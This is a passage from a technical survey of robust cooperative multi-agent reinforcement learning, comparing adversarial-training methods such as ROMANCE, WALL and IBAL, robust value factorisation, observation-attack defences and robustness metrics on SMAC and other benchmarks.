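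Phan and colleagues attribute the small loss of cooperation to the extra work of training with adversaries. The rule for choosing adversaries may also contribute, because it rounds their number up. A team of four has one, two, three or four adversaries with equal probability and almost never trains with none. In a two-agent team, every honest agent would have an adversary as its partner, so RADAR would learn to give up the payoff of 11 for (A, A) in the climbing game.

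Training with a fixed share of adversaries worked less reliably. In the 16-agent factory, making half the team adversaries was clearly better than training with none, but in the 4-agent factory it was worse on average. With only one honest agent, the team improved fastest at first, then declined as the adversaries learned to delay that agent.

In one direct comparison, a joint value function made the team more robust. Phan and colleagues also trained a team with the same random adversaries but with independent learners, and RADAR clearly did better. They attribute this to credit assignment, because both the honest agents and the adversaries have to learn to work together.

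### ROMANCE, WALL and interaction-breaking training

Later methods replace the adversarial teammates with a program that overrides some of the team's actions or alters its observations. If the attacker is fixed, it can be treated as part of the environment. The agents choose their actions, the attacker changes some of them, and the environment moves to its next state. For the agents, this is another Dec-POMDP with different transition probabilities, so a standard algorithm such as QMIX can train on it unchanged. The equivalence covers only the attacker used in training, so the team's robustness to a real attacker depends on whether the two are similar.

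**ROMANCE.** An attacker trained against one team may keep exploiting the same weakness, and the team may then learn to counter only that attacker. RARL, an older method, has this problem because it uses a single attacker. RAP draws at random from several attackers. ROMANCE (2023) also makes them behave differently from one another. It evolves a population of n attackers φ_1, …, φ_n to minimise

(1/n) · Σ L_opt(φ_j) − α · L_div

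where L_opt falls as attacker j lowers the team's reward, and L_div measures how much the attackers' behaviour differs. This population is the source of the EGA attack.

In **WALL**, Lee and colleagues train the team against their own Wolfpack attack, which lowers Q_tot by overriding one agent and then the agents likely to help it. They started each method from a QMIX team with 1 million steps of ordinary training and trained it for 3 million steps. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over six SMAC maps.

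| Attacker in training | No attack | Random actions | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (QMIX) | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| One adaptive attacker (RARL) | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| Several attackers (RAP) | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Diverse attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

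Training against ROMANCE's varied attackers prepared the team well for EGA attacks, but it was no better than training against random actions as preparation for Wolfpack attacks. All of ROMANCE's attackers override one agent at a time, so the team did not train against coordinated attacks on several agents.

WALL resisted even EGA better than ROMANCE did. This may be partly because the Wolfpack attack overrides more actions than EGA on most maps, so the WALL team trained under heavier attack. On 3m, where the two attacks can override the same number of actions, WALL won 87.0% of battles against EGA and ROMANCE won 85.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On 3s_vs_3z, the other map with equal limits, WALL won 98.7% and ROMANCE won 91.0%.

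Making the attack heavier helps only up to a point. On 8m, WALL teams were most robust when the attack overrode three helpers, and training deteriorated with four. Lee and colleagues also found that choosing the first victim at random produced more robust teams than choosing the agent whose deviation would lower Q_tot most. Random choice gave the team more varied situations to learn from, which helped more than a slightly stronger attack.

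**Interaction-breaking training.** *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from 2026, replaces value with influence as the attacker's objective. Its method, IBAL, trains the team against the paper's own attack, which separates two random groups of agents, G1 and G2. Using o′ for the next observations and a for the actions, the attack measures G2's influence on G1 as

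I(o′_G1, a_G1 ; a_G2) = I(o′_G1 ; a_G2 | a_G1) + I(a_G1 ; a_G2)

with the agents' shared history taken as given. The first term on the right is what G1's agents can learn about the other group by observing it, and the attack reduces it by setting the most informative parts of their observations to zero. The second term measures how closely the two groups coordinate their actions, and the attack reduces it by overriding some of G1's actions.

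To make training harder as the team improves, IBAL multiplies the upper limit on the probability of overriding G1's actions by 1.1 whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles. The size of G1 is random, from zero to a maximum of no more than half the team. When G1 is empty, there is no attack, so about half of the training battles are normal on maps where the maximum is one agent.

### Attacks that were not part of the training

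In the 2026 paper, every method trained for 10 million steps after a shared start with QMIX and was then tested under the same six conditions. The table shows the paper's results averaged over six SMAC maps. The random attack here combines noisy observations with random actions.

| Attacker in training | No attack | Random | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
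| None (QMIX) | 97 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
| FGSM | 97 | 84 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
| EGA (ROMANCE) | 98 | 83 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 98 | 85 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| Interaction-breaking (IBAL) | 99 | 89 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

Teams can overfit to their attacker. The team trained against FGSM won 97% of battles under FGSM but only 71% under EGA, which overrides actions instead of altering observations. WALL won 92% under Wolfpack but 14% under the interaction-breaking attack. IBAL did well in every condition and even beat ROMANCE under EGA, ROMANCE's own training attack, by 93% to 89%. IBAL won less often than WALL under Wolfpack (86%) and less often than the FGSM team under FGSM (93%).

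The last column partly reflects the strength of the attack. Under the test settings for 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, the interaction-breaking attacker overrides its victim's actions at every step and also hides the two groups from each other. EGA and Wolfpack can interfere for only a few steps in each battle. WALL's 14% may therefore be due as much to the attack being stronger as to it being unfamiliar.

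The attackers in these tests came from separate training runs, so they were not tailored to the finished teams. Training an adversary specifically against a WALL or IBAL team, as Li and colleagues did with M3DDPG, might lead to more damage than the table shows.

In the most informative test, one randomly chosen unit was disabled and the rest of the team fought without it. No attacker was involved. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

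| Map | QMIX | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 5.2 | 55.4 | 37.5 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 81.7 |
| 8m | 13.3 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 80.8 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| MMM | 51.0 | 71.9 | 77.1 | 92.7 |

In the earlier attacks on single units, the QMIX team's fragility on 2s3z came mostly from its training rather than from the task. The team lost nearly every battle after an adversary took over one Stalker, but these results show that four units can win about four battles in five on that map if they have learned to. On 3m the task matters more, since even IBAL lost three quarters of its battles.

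The joint value function alone does not explain the fragility either, because IBAL uses the same QMIX mixer as the fragile team but trains it on different experience. IBAL also worked with MAPPO, whose critic has no mixer. Under the interaction-breaking attack, win rates rose from 4.7% with ordinary MAPPO to 97.4% with IBAL on 3s_vs_3z, from 11.3% to 95.3% on 2s3z, and from 4.7% to 95.0% on 8m.

IBAL had an advantage in the disabled-unit test because its training resembled the test. An agent that teammates cannot see and whose actions the attacker overrides is almost as useless to them as a disabled one. The team still had to learn to manage without it. In replays of 8m, a healthier marine moved forward when another became vulnerable. On MMM, when the attack drove the medivac away, wounded units went to it for healing and then returned to the fight.

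### Excessive caution and performance without an attack

The main objection to adversarial training is that it makes teams too cautious, as minimax does in the climbing game. Results without an attack give this some support for the older methods. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training with RARL's single attacker lowered the average win rate from 98.7% to 92.5%, and training with RAP lowered it to 94.7%. RARL's drop may be due more to unstable training than to caution. On 1c3s5z, teams trained with RARL won 84.0% of battles on average, with a standard deviation of 33.7 over five runs, as one would expect if four runs succeeded and one failed badly.

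WALL and IBAL showed no measurable loss in performance. IBAL also did better than QMIX on SMACv2, where the units and starting positions vary. Without an attack, it won 78.1% of battles on the Terran map (QMIX won 60.9%), 51.6% on the Zerg map (45.3%) and 77.2% on the Protoss map (54.7%). The disturbances may have stopped the agents from memorising one way to win. Random actions in training also helped on the Terran and Protoss maps but lowered the win rate on the Zerg map, so disturbance alone does not explain all of the gain.

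This is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems. Ordinary QMIX teams already win about 97% of battles on the six SMAC maps, so a small loss of skill would be hard to detect. More importantly, these maps may not involve a choice like the one between A and C. If a healthier marine moves forward to protect a wounded one, the team probably fights well whether or not any agent is compromised. In the climbing game, however, guarding against a hostile teammate necessarily lowers an honest team's score by 6 points. A fair test of overcaution would need tasks in which the best joint action is worth much less when one agent deviates.

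In such tasks, the share of training episodes with an attack acts as the probability of compromise. In the climbing game, a team whose column agent is hostile in more than one sixth of training episodes should learn to play C. A developer who attacks in half of the episodes to speed up training may therefore get a team suited to a much higher risk of compromise than it will actually face.

Too much caution can lower a team's reward even when it is under attack. *Robust multi-agent Q-learning in cooperative games with adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021) compares minimax-Q, ordinary Q-learning and the paper's own method, RoM-Q, which learns robust policies without simulating attacks in training. RoM-Q earned the most reward under every attack tested. A minimax policy gives up reward to guard against the worst possible behaviour, which is wasteful if the real attacker cannot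 do that much harm.

### Acting on beliefs about teammates

An agent that could tell whether its teammate was compromised could adjust its caution accordingly instead of using one level for every episode. EIR-MAPPO, a 2024 version of MAPPO, has each agent infer from experience whether its teammates are Byzantine, and gives this belief to both the policy and the critic. The critic needs it because the same joint plan has different values with different teammates. In the climbing game, planning for (A, A) is worth 11 with an honest column agent and −30 with a hostile one. A critic without the belief can learn only an average of the two.

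The belief turns the fixed threshold of 1/6 into a rule that the agent can apply as evidence arrives. Suppose that the initial probability of compromise is 0.2, which is high enough to make C the better choice. Before choosing, the row agent sees its teammate make one move. An honest teammate makes the expected move 90% of the time, and a compromised one makes it 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of compromise becomes

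(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12 after the expected move

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56 after an unexpected one

The agent should play A after the first result, which is below 1/6, and C after the second, which is above it. If an honest teammate follows the same rule, the team earns 6.0 on average in the first case, which happens 82% of the time, and 2.2 in the second. The overall average is 5.3, compared with 4.0 for always playing C, so one piece of fairly weak evidence recovers much of the reward the team would lose by always being cautious.

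A patient adversary can exploit this rule by making the expected move as often as an honest teammate would. The move is then not evidence of honesty, so the true probability of compromise is still 0.2. But the row agent lowers its estimate to 0.12 and plays A, for an average payoff of 2.8 instead of 4.0. Backdoored agents do this by design, cooperating until they see the trigger.

An agent's beliefs therefore have to allow for adversaries that know how it reasons, which makes this a problem in game theory as well as statistics. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) describes a theory that models the problem as a game with a prior probability for each hidden type of agent. The theory establishes that a robust equilibrium exists and that actor-critic training eventually converges. The developer still has to supply the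 prior. In the climbing game, setting it at 0.1 when the true risk is 0.2 would produce a team that plays A before seeing any evidence.

### Learning while a hidden teammate interferes

Sun and Wang study a team that has no such prior and must learn during the attack. An unknown but fixed set of agents is compromised. At each step, a central policy plans an action for every agent, and the compromised agents see the whole plan and may replace their own actions. The learner sees the state, the plan and the reward, but never finds out which agents are compromised or what actions they take.

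The best policies depend on what the adversary knows. Suppose two agents earn 10 if they both go left or both go right, and 0 if they split up. If an adversary controls one agent and sees the other's plan, it can always go the other way, so the team earns nothing. If the adversary must choose without seeing the plan, the honest agent can toss a coin and earn 5 on average. Sun and Wang prove that a team needs no randomness against an adversary that sees the plan, but sometimes needs it against one that does not.

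One way to judge a policy is by its *security value*, W(π), the reward it would earn if the agents that are actually compromised acted to minimize that reward. This measure is less pessimistic than minimax, which treats every teammate as hostile. If nobody is compromised in the climbing game, the best security value, v*, is 11 and the team should play (A, A). If the column agent is compromised, v* is 0 and the row agent should play C.

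The *security regret* adds up how far each policy π_k falls short of v* over K episodes. Sun and Wang split it into two parts, using m_k for the expected reward of policy π_k under the attack that actually takes place:

Σ (v* − W(π_k)) = Σ (v* − m_k) + Σ (m_k − W(π_k))

The team can reduce the first sum by learning from its rewards. The second sum, the *response gap*, is the difference between what the adversary did and the worst it could have done, and the team cannot determine this difference from its rewards.

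For example, suppose the column agent is compromised but plays A as planned, waiting for a better moment. The team plays (A, A) and earns 11 each time. The security value of (A, A) is −30, so each episode adds 30 to the security regret. The first sum contributes 0 − 11 = −11 and the response gap contributes 11 − (−30) = 41. The team observes the same thing it would with an honest teammate. Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general. They construct two situations that produce identical observations and show that any learner has an expected security regret of at least K/2 in one of them.

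Their own algorithm does nearly as well as this limit allows. With S states, H steps per episode, A joint actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its expected security regret is at most

114 · H² · S · √(A · K · Λ) + the expected response gap

where Λ grows only logarithmically with K. If the adversary always does its worst, the response gap is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The learner does not have to identify the compromised agents to achieve this.

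The guarantee is far from practical use. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the climbing game has H = 1, S = 1 and A = 9, and the bound improves on the trivial limit of 1 per episode only after about 12 million plays. The algorithm also relies on an optimisation step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method. The result does not cover teams whose members act on their own observations, because a central policy sees the full state and plans every agent's action.

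## Building worst cases into the joint value function

Adversarial training prepares a team for the attackers it meets in training. Another approach needs no simulated attacker. The developer specifies a set of environments that the team might face, and the algorithm learns a joint value function that estimates how much each joint action is worth in the worst of them. The method comes from research on robust Markov decision processes, where the uncertainty is usually about the transition probabilities. For example, a heater may warm a room more slowly than it does in the simulator. This kind of uncertainty only partly describes a hostile teammate.

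### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary joint value function adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step. The robust version takes a minimum over the environments in the set:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · min E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here a is a joint action, the minimum is over the transition probabilities in the set, and the maximum is over the next joint action a′. Suppose a joint action earns 1 and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its ordinary value is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If the lowest probability of the good state in the set is 0.7, its robust value is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.

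An algorithm can solve the equation by applying it repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the solution is the true worst case only if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the environment can choose its worst transitions in each state independently of the other states. Qu and colleagues, whose method appears below, assume this independence for every combination of history and joint action.

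Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. A colder climate affects a building in every state at once, but a rectangular set also contains environments that are cold in some states and hot in others. The worst case can therefore combine the worse climate for each state, which makes the values more pessimistic than necessary. The advantage of a rectangular set is that, if it is also convex, one policy is best from every starting state, and a single environment in the set is the worst case for that policy.

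### When each agent prepares for its own worst case

In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) ask whether value decomposition still works with robust values. They define distributionally robust IGM (DrIGM) by replacing the ordinary values in the IGM condition with robust ones, so that each agent's best robust action is its part of the team's best robust joint action.

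Qu and colleagues show that the obvious approach, giving each agent the worst case of its own values, can fail. Their example has two agents, two actions each and two possible environments.

| Joint action | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

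The team should play (1, 1) or (2, 2). In each environment, the joint values are exact sums of individual values, so VDN could represent them perfectly.

| Agent and action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Agent's own worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

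When each agent chooses by its own worst case, agent 1 picks action 2 and agent 2 picks action 1. The team plays (2, 1), which guarantees only 0.6.

### One shared worst case

Qu and colleagues' remedy is to make all the agents prepare for the same environment:

1. Find the joint action with the best worst case.
2. Find the environment in which that joint action does worst.
3. Give every agent its individual values from that environment.

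The agents' choices then provably agree with the team's best robust joint action if every environment in the set has individual values that satisfy IGM. The result extends to VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. QTRAN learns a separate joint value function and penalises certain mismatches between it and the sum of the agents' values.

Qu and colleagues' own counterexample shows that the remedy needs more care. The joint action (1, 1) is worth 0.7 in both environments, so either environment counts as its worst case. If both agents use environment 1, they play (2, 1), and if both use environment 2, they play (1, 2), which guarantees only 0.4. Qu and colleagues get the agents to agree on (1, 1) by taking agent 1's values from environment 2 and agent 2's from environment 1, so the agents do not share a worst case.

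The example breaks the theorem's assumptions because a set with only these two environments is not rectangular. A rectangular set would also contain an environment that behaves like environment 1 after (1, 2) and like environment 2 after (2, 1). That environment's joint values are the worst-case column of the first table, so it is the worst environment for all four joint actions. The proof works if the agents take their values from such an environment.

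However, neither VDN nor QMIX can represent that environment. Agent 1 does better with action 1 if agent 2 plays action 1 (0.7 against 0.6), but with action 2 if agent 2 plays action 2 (0.7 against 0.4). VDN's sum and QMIX's monotone mixer cannot make an agent's ranking of its actions depend on the other agent's action. Making the set rectangular can therefore add environments that these methods cannot decompose, even when they can decompose every environment the developer had in mind.

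Qu and colleagues give a second example that shows the reverse. VDN cannot represent the values in the training environment, but it can represent the worst-case values because every joint action is worth 0.4. These robust values don't help the team choose between actions, so it might play (1, 2), worth 0.4 in the training environment, when (2, 1) is worth 1.0 there.

### The lower bound and its condition

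If the real environment belongs to the set, then

robust Q_tot(h, a) ≤ real Q_tot(h, a), for every joint history h and joint action a

The inequality holds because a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value for any of its members. Its right-hand side assumes that the team plays as well as possible in the real environment after taking action a, which a team trained elsewhere may not do. Grand-Clément's results imply a more useful guarantee, that the robust policy itself earns at least its robust value in every environment in the set. Both statements concern exact values, which a neural network only estimates.

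### Contamination shortens the horizon

Qu and colleagues use two kinds of set. In a *contamination* set, the environment follows the training simulator with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise sends the team wherever it likes. The worst destination is the state with the lowest value, so the learning target becomes

r + γ · [ (1 − ρ) · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ] + ρ · lowest state value ]

They then assume that the task has a "fail state", which the team can never leave and where it earns nothing. If no state is worse, the lowest value is 0 and the target simplifies to

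r + γ(1 − ρ) · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), falls from 100 steps to about 9. Even ρ = 0.01 halves the horizon to about 50 steps.

Contamination training is therefore ordinary VDN, QMIX or QTRAN training with a lower discount factor. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that the two always lead to the same optimal policy, and cites this as evidence of contamination sets' "limited applicability". Conversely, *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that lowering the discount factor amounts to pessimism over a set of models, and that this simple change gives reasonable results on fixed datasets. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under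 Strong Duality* (2024) recommends testing the policy with the original discount factor, because the lower one serves only to make training robust.

The fail-state assumption does not hold in Qu and colleagues' main experiment. Rewards in their building task are never positive, so a state that earned 0 forever would be the best state, not the worst. If a team earns −1 at every step, its true value with γ = 0.99 is −100. Lowering the discount factor to 0.891 gives an estimate of about −9, which is not a lower bound. The best policy under contamination stays the same, because the missing term is equal for all joint actions.

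The other kind of set uses total variation (TV), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It lets the environment move up to ρ of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst. Suppose that a safe joint action leads to a state worth 6, and a risky one leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.65 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. If ρ is 0.2 and the worst state is worth 0, the expected next values are:

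| Joint action | Ordinary | Contamination | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Risky | 6.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

Contamination scales both values by 0.8, so their order doesn't change. Total variation (TV) removes probability only from the outcome worth 10, so the team switches to the safe action.

### Results in buildings and in StarCraft

In Qu and colleagues' building task, each agent controls the heating of one zone, and the team loses reward for using energy and for missing the target temperatures. Qu and colleagues trained the teams on Tucson's climate and tested them in other cities and seasons. The hardest test combined New York's climate with a different season. The table shows the average reward, rescaled so that higher is better, with the standard error over five training runs.

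| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |
| Robust, TV | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |

VDN with TV had the clearest gain, 0.187, which is about three times its standard error. The gains for QMIX and QTRAN could be due to chance. GroupDR, an earlier robust method that trains on several climates, did as well as the TV method with VDN but worse than ordinary training with QMIX and QTRAN. Qu and colleagues chose ρ by testing on Tampa and Honolulu, so the robust teams benefited from some information about other climates that the ordinary teams lacked. When only the season changed, the TV method gained between 0.02 and 0.05.

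Qu and colleagues also tested contamination on the SMAC map 3s_vs_5z, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to each agent's observation of the enemies' normalised positions. Small values of ρ clearly raised the win rates of VDN and QMIX, but larger values lowered them. They attribute the decline to excessive caution. Short-sightedness is a more exact description under contamination, because a team with a large ρ gives little weight to anything beyond the next few steps.

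The lower bound probably does not apply to either experiment. The contamination guarantee requires each original outcome to keep at least 1 − ρ of its original probability. Continuous noise changes the observations almost every time an enemy is in view, so the real environment lies outside the contamination set unless ρ is close to 1. A different climate also changes the temperature at nearly every step. The gains are evidence that the method can help where its guarantee does not apply.

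### Does the guarantee cover a hostile teammate?

These experiments used random noise and changes in climate, with no adversary. But as in adversarial training, a compromised teammate amounts to a change in the other agents' environment, so the guarantee covers this case if the change lies inside the set.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, worked out the connection for a single agent whose action an adversary replaces with probability α. The agent then effectively faces

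transitions (1 − α) · P + α · P_adv, and rewards (1 − α) · R + α · R_adv

where P_adv and R_adv are the transitions and rewards under the adversary's actions. The transitions have the same form as a contamination set with ρ = α. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that sets of this kind are also closely related to TV sets. The rewards change too, though, and Qu and colleagues' equation leaves the immediate reward fixed.

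In the climbing game, this omission removes all the protection. The game ends after one joint action, so there are no later transitions to make worse. The robust values therefore equal the ordinary payoffs, and the team plays (A, A) for every value of ρ, even though a hostile column agent could change the payoff from 11 to −30. If the model of Tessler and colleagues applied to the column agent alone, α would be the probability of compromise, and the team would correctly switch to C when α exceeded 1/6.

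Treating the reward as uncertain too would still not cover every adversary. If an adversary controls an agent throughout, α is 1. A contamination set that includes every such deviation would need ρ = 1, which reduces the discount factor to 0 and makes the team ignore the future. An adversary who interferes rarely can also fall outside the set, because ρ limits the change in each state rather than the total number of attacks. The Wolfpack attack, for instance, overrides actions in only a few steps of a battle, but does so with certainty in those steps.

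The contamination set is also too pessimistic because it lets the environment send the team from any state to the worst state in the whole task, whereas a compromised agent can cause only the transitions its own actions make possible.

Much of the recent theory of robustness with several agents aims for an equilibrium rather than the team's best outcome. As *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) describes it, each agent has its own set of possible environments, and at equilibrium no agent can improve its worst case by changing only its own policy. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) adopts a kind of set from earlier work, in which each agent responds to the combined uncertainty that all the others create. With these sets, the amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially with the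 number of agents. But an equilibrium may be a poor result for a team. In the climbing game, (B, B) is an equilibrium worth 7, although (A, A) is worth 11.

### Why false observations are harder

An observation attack changes what the agents perceive without changing the environment. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) model this problem as a *state-adversarial Markov game*. Each agent has its own adversary, which sees the true state and shows the agent another state from a permitted set. The paper proves that there may be no single policy with the best worst-case value in every state.

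For example, suppose an agent should choose L in state 1 and R in state 2, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. An agent that always chooses L is guaranteed 1 in state 1 but gets 0 in state 2, and always choosing R reverses these results. No policy can guarantee 1 in both states. This conflict does not arise in a convex rectangular robust decision process, because the agent knows which state it is in.

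Han and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium covering all states may not exist. They propose maximising the average worst-case value, weighted by the probability of each starting state, and prove that a policy that does this always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. In the example, an agent that starts in state 1 with probability 0.7 should always choose L.

The RMA3C algorithm gives each agent an actor, an adversary network and a critic. The critic sees the true state and all the agents' actions, while the actor sees only the altered state. The actor's updates raise the team's expected return, and the adversary's updates lower it. On the particle task of covering landmarks, RMA3C scored −401 on average against trained adversaries, compared with −538 for MADDPG, −516 for M3DDPG and −572 for MAPPO. MADDPG scored −389 without disturbance. The adversaries in this test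 had learned alongside the RMA3C agents, so a new adversary trained against the finished team might lower the score further.

### Training QMIX to keep its choices

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, take advantage of monotone mixing. If no agent's preferred action changes under attack, the joint action does not change either, so they can protect each agent's network separately. One of their methods adds a penalty to the QMIX loss for each agent:

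max [ Q_i(o_i + δ, a_i) − Q_i(o_i + δ, best action) ], with the maximum over small changes δ and over the other actions a_i

The penalty falls as the best action's lead over the alternatives grows, down to a fixed limit, so it encourages a safety margin. The other three methods train the team against different attackers: FGSM; ATLA, which learns the false observations directly; and PA-AD, which learns only the target actions. In the tests, the attacker disturbed every agent at every step. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over four SMAC maps.

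| Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 99.5 | 1.3 | 61.3 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | 94.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 85.0 |
| Penalty | 83.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 84.0 |
| ATLA | 85.8 | 0.8 | 75.5 | 3.8 |
| PA-AD | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 95.5 |

PA-AD gave the best overall protection, with no loss of performance in normal battles. ATLA training failed almost completely against the FGSM and PA-AD attacks. Its adversary had to produce false observations for every agent at once, and its training was unstable. The penalty's low average in normal battles comes from the map 3m, where the team won only 34% of those battles but 97% under FGSM. The team had trained against FGSM attacks, so it may have learned to expect them.

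A team may achieve a high win rate under attack without having learned to interpret false observations. Ellis and colleagues showed that a team can play 2s3z, one of the four maps, without observations. On that map, a team could resist the attacks by ignoring what it perceives.

### Smooth policies and smooth joint values

ERNIE, a method that Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) present in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, penalises any large change in an agent's behaviour after a small change in its observation:

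penalty = max D( π_i(o_i + δ), π_i(o_i) ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε

where D measures the difference between the two outputs. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the joint policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the change in what it observes, an attack can change the team's value by at most

2Lε / (1 − γ)²

The bound is informative only for fairly short horizons or very smooth policies. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2, while the team's value can range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 200, which is as wide as the entire range of possible values.

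In tests on a four-agent traffic network, ERNIE kept reward steadier than ordinary training did when car speed, road layout or observation accuracy changed. Training with random noise helped against similar noise but not against changes in car speed. Bukharin and colleagues also found that the penalty could destabilise training. They reduced the problem by making each policy update account for how the worst perturbation would change in response.

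A variant called ERNIE-A applies the same idea to the joint value function, to protect the team against teammates that misbehave. It penalises

max [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ]², over joint actions a′ that differ from a in at most K agents' actions

Bukharin and colleagues found K = 1 sufficient. In their traffic tests, an adversary changed the action of a randomly chosen agent 3% or 5% of the time, and ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than the baselines.

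ERNIE-A's penalty smooths the joint value function rather than estimating a worst case. In the climbing game, it would pull the 11 for (A, A) and the −30 for a deviation towards each other. Lowering the 11 may steer the team to a safer action, but raising the −30 makes the deviation look less harmful than it is. The penalty also applies when a deviation would help the team. ERNIE-A is best suited to tasks where no single agent should matter much, such as managing traffic across many junctions. In Move Box, the box moves only if both agents push, so an accurate joint value function has to change sharply when one agent stops pushing. The penalty would smooth out that change and make the function less accurate.

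## How robustness is measured and what comparative tests show

Researchers report the results of attacks in different units, and the choice of unit can decide which team looks more robust. The usual measures are:

- *clean return*, the average reward per episode without interference;
- *attacked return*, the same average while an adversary interferes;
- *relative drop*, the difference between the two divided by the clean return;
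- *win rate* or success rate, the share of episodes in which the team reaches a fixed goal;
- *recovery*, the reward the team earns once the interference has stopped.

Two invented teams show how these can conflict.

| | Clean return | Attacked return | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Team B | 70 | 56 | 20% |

Team B has the smaller relative drop, but Team A earns more reward with or without an attack. Most defended teams in the SAJA experiments were like Team A when compared with undefended ones. The relative drop also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If every episode's reward were 100 points higher, the drops would shrink to 20% and about 8%, although the attack would still remove the same number of points.

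When teams lose almost every battle, win rates barely show differences in how well they perform. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one Stalker to sabotage its team on 2s3z. The QMIX and MAPPO teams each lost all 32 battles, but their average rewards were 10.07 and 11.59 out of 20, respectively.

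Return can also fail to reflect damage. *OmniPiano* (2026) added noise to the observations of independent PPO agents that play the piano with simulated robot hands. The return stayed close to normal, but the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong notes, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. Andam and colleagues recommend measuring episode length as well, because an attack that only delays a team still makes it use more energy and time. Their observation-only attack lengthened foraging episodes by up to 286% at the largest perturbation, while small perturbations sometimes shortened them slightly.

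An average over several attacks can also hide how poorly agents perform under the most effective one. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents had to reach their destinations on a small grid under 21 attack settings. Undefended agents succeeded 95.8% of the time without an attack and 2.5% in the worst setting. Adversarial training raised the worst result to 59.2%. Adding a training term that widens the policy's safety margin raised it to 77.5%, but improved the average over all 21 settings by only 2.4 points.

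### A large study of robustness and recovery

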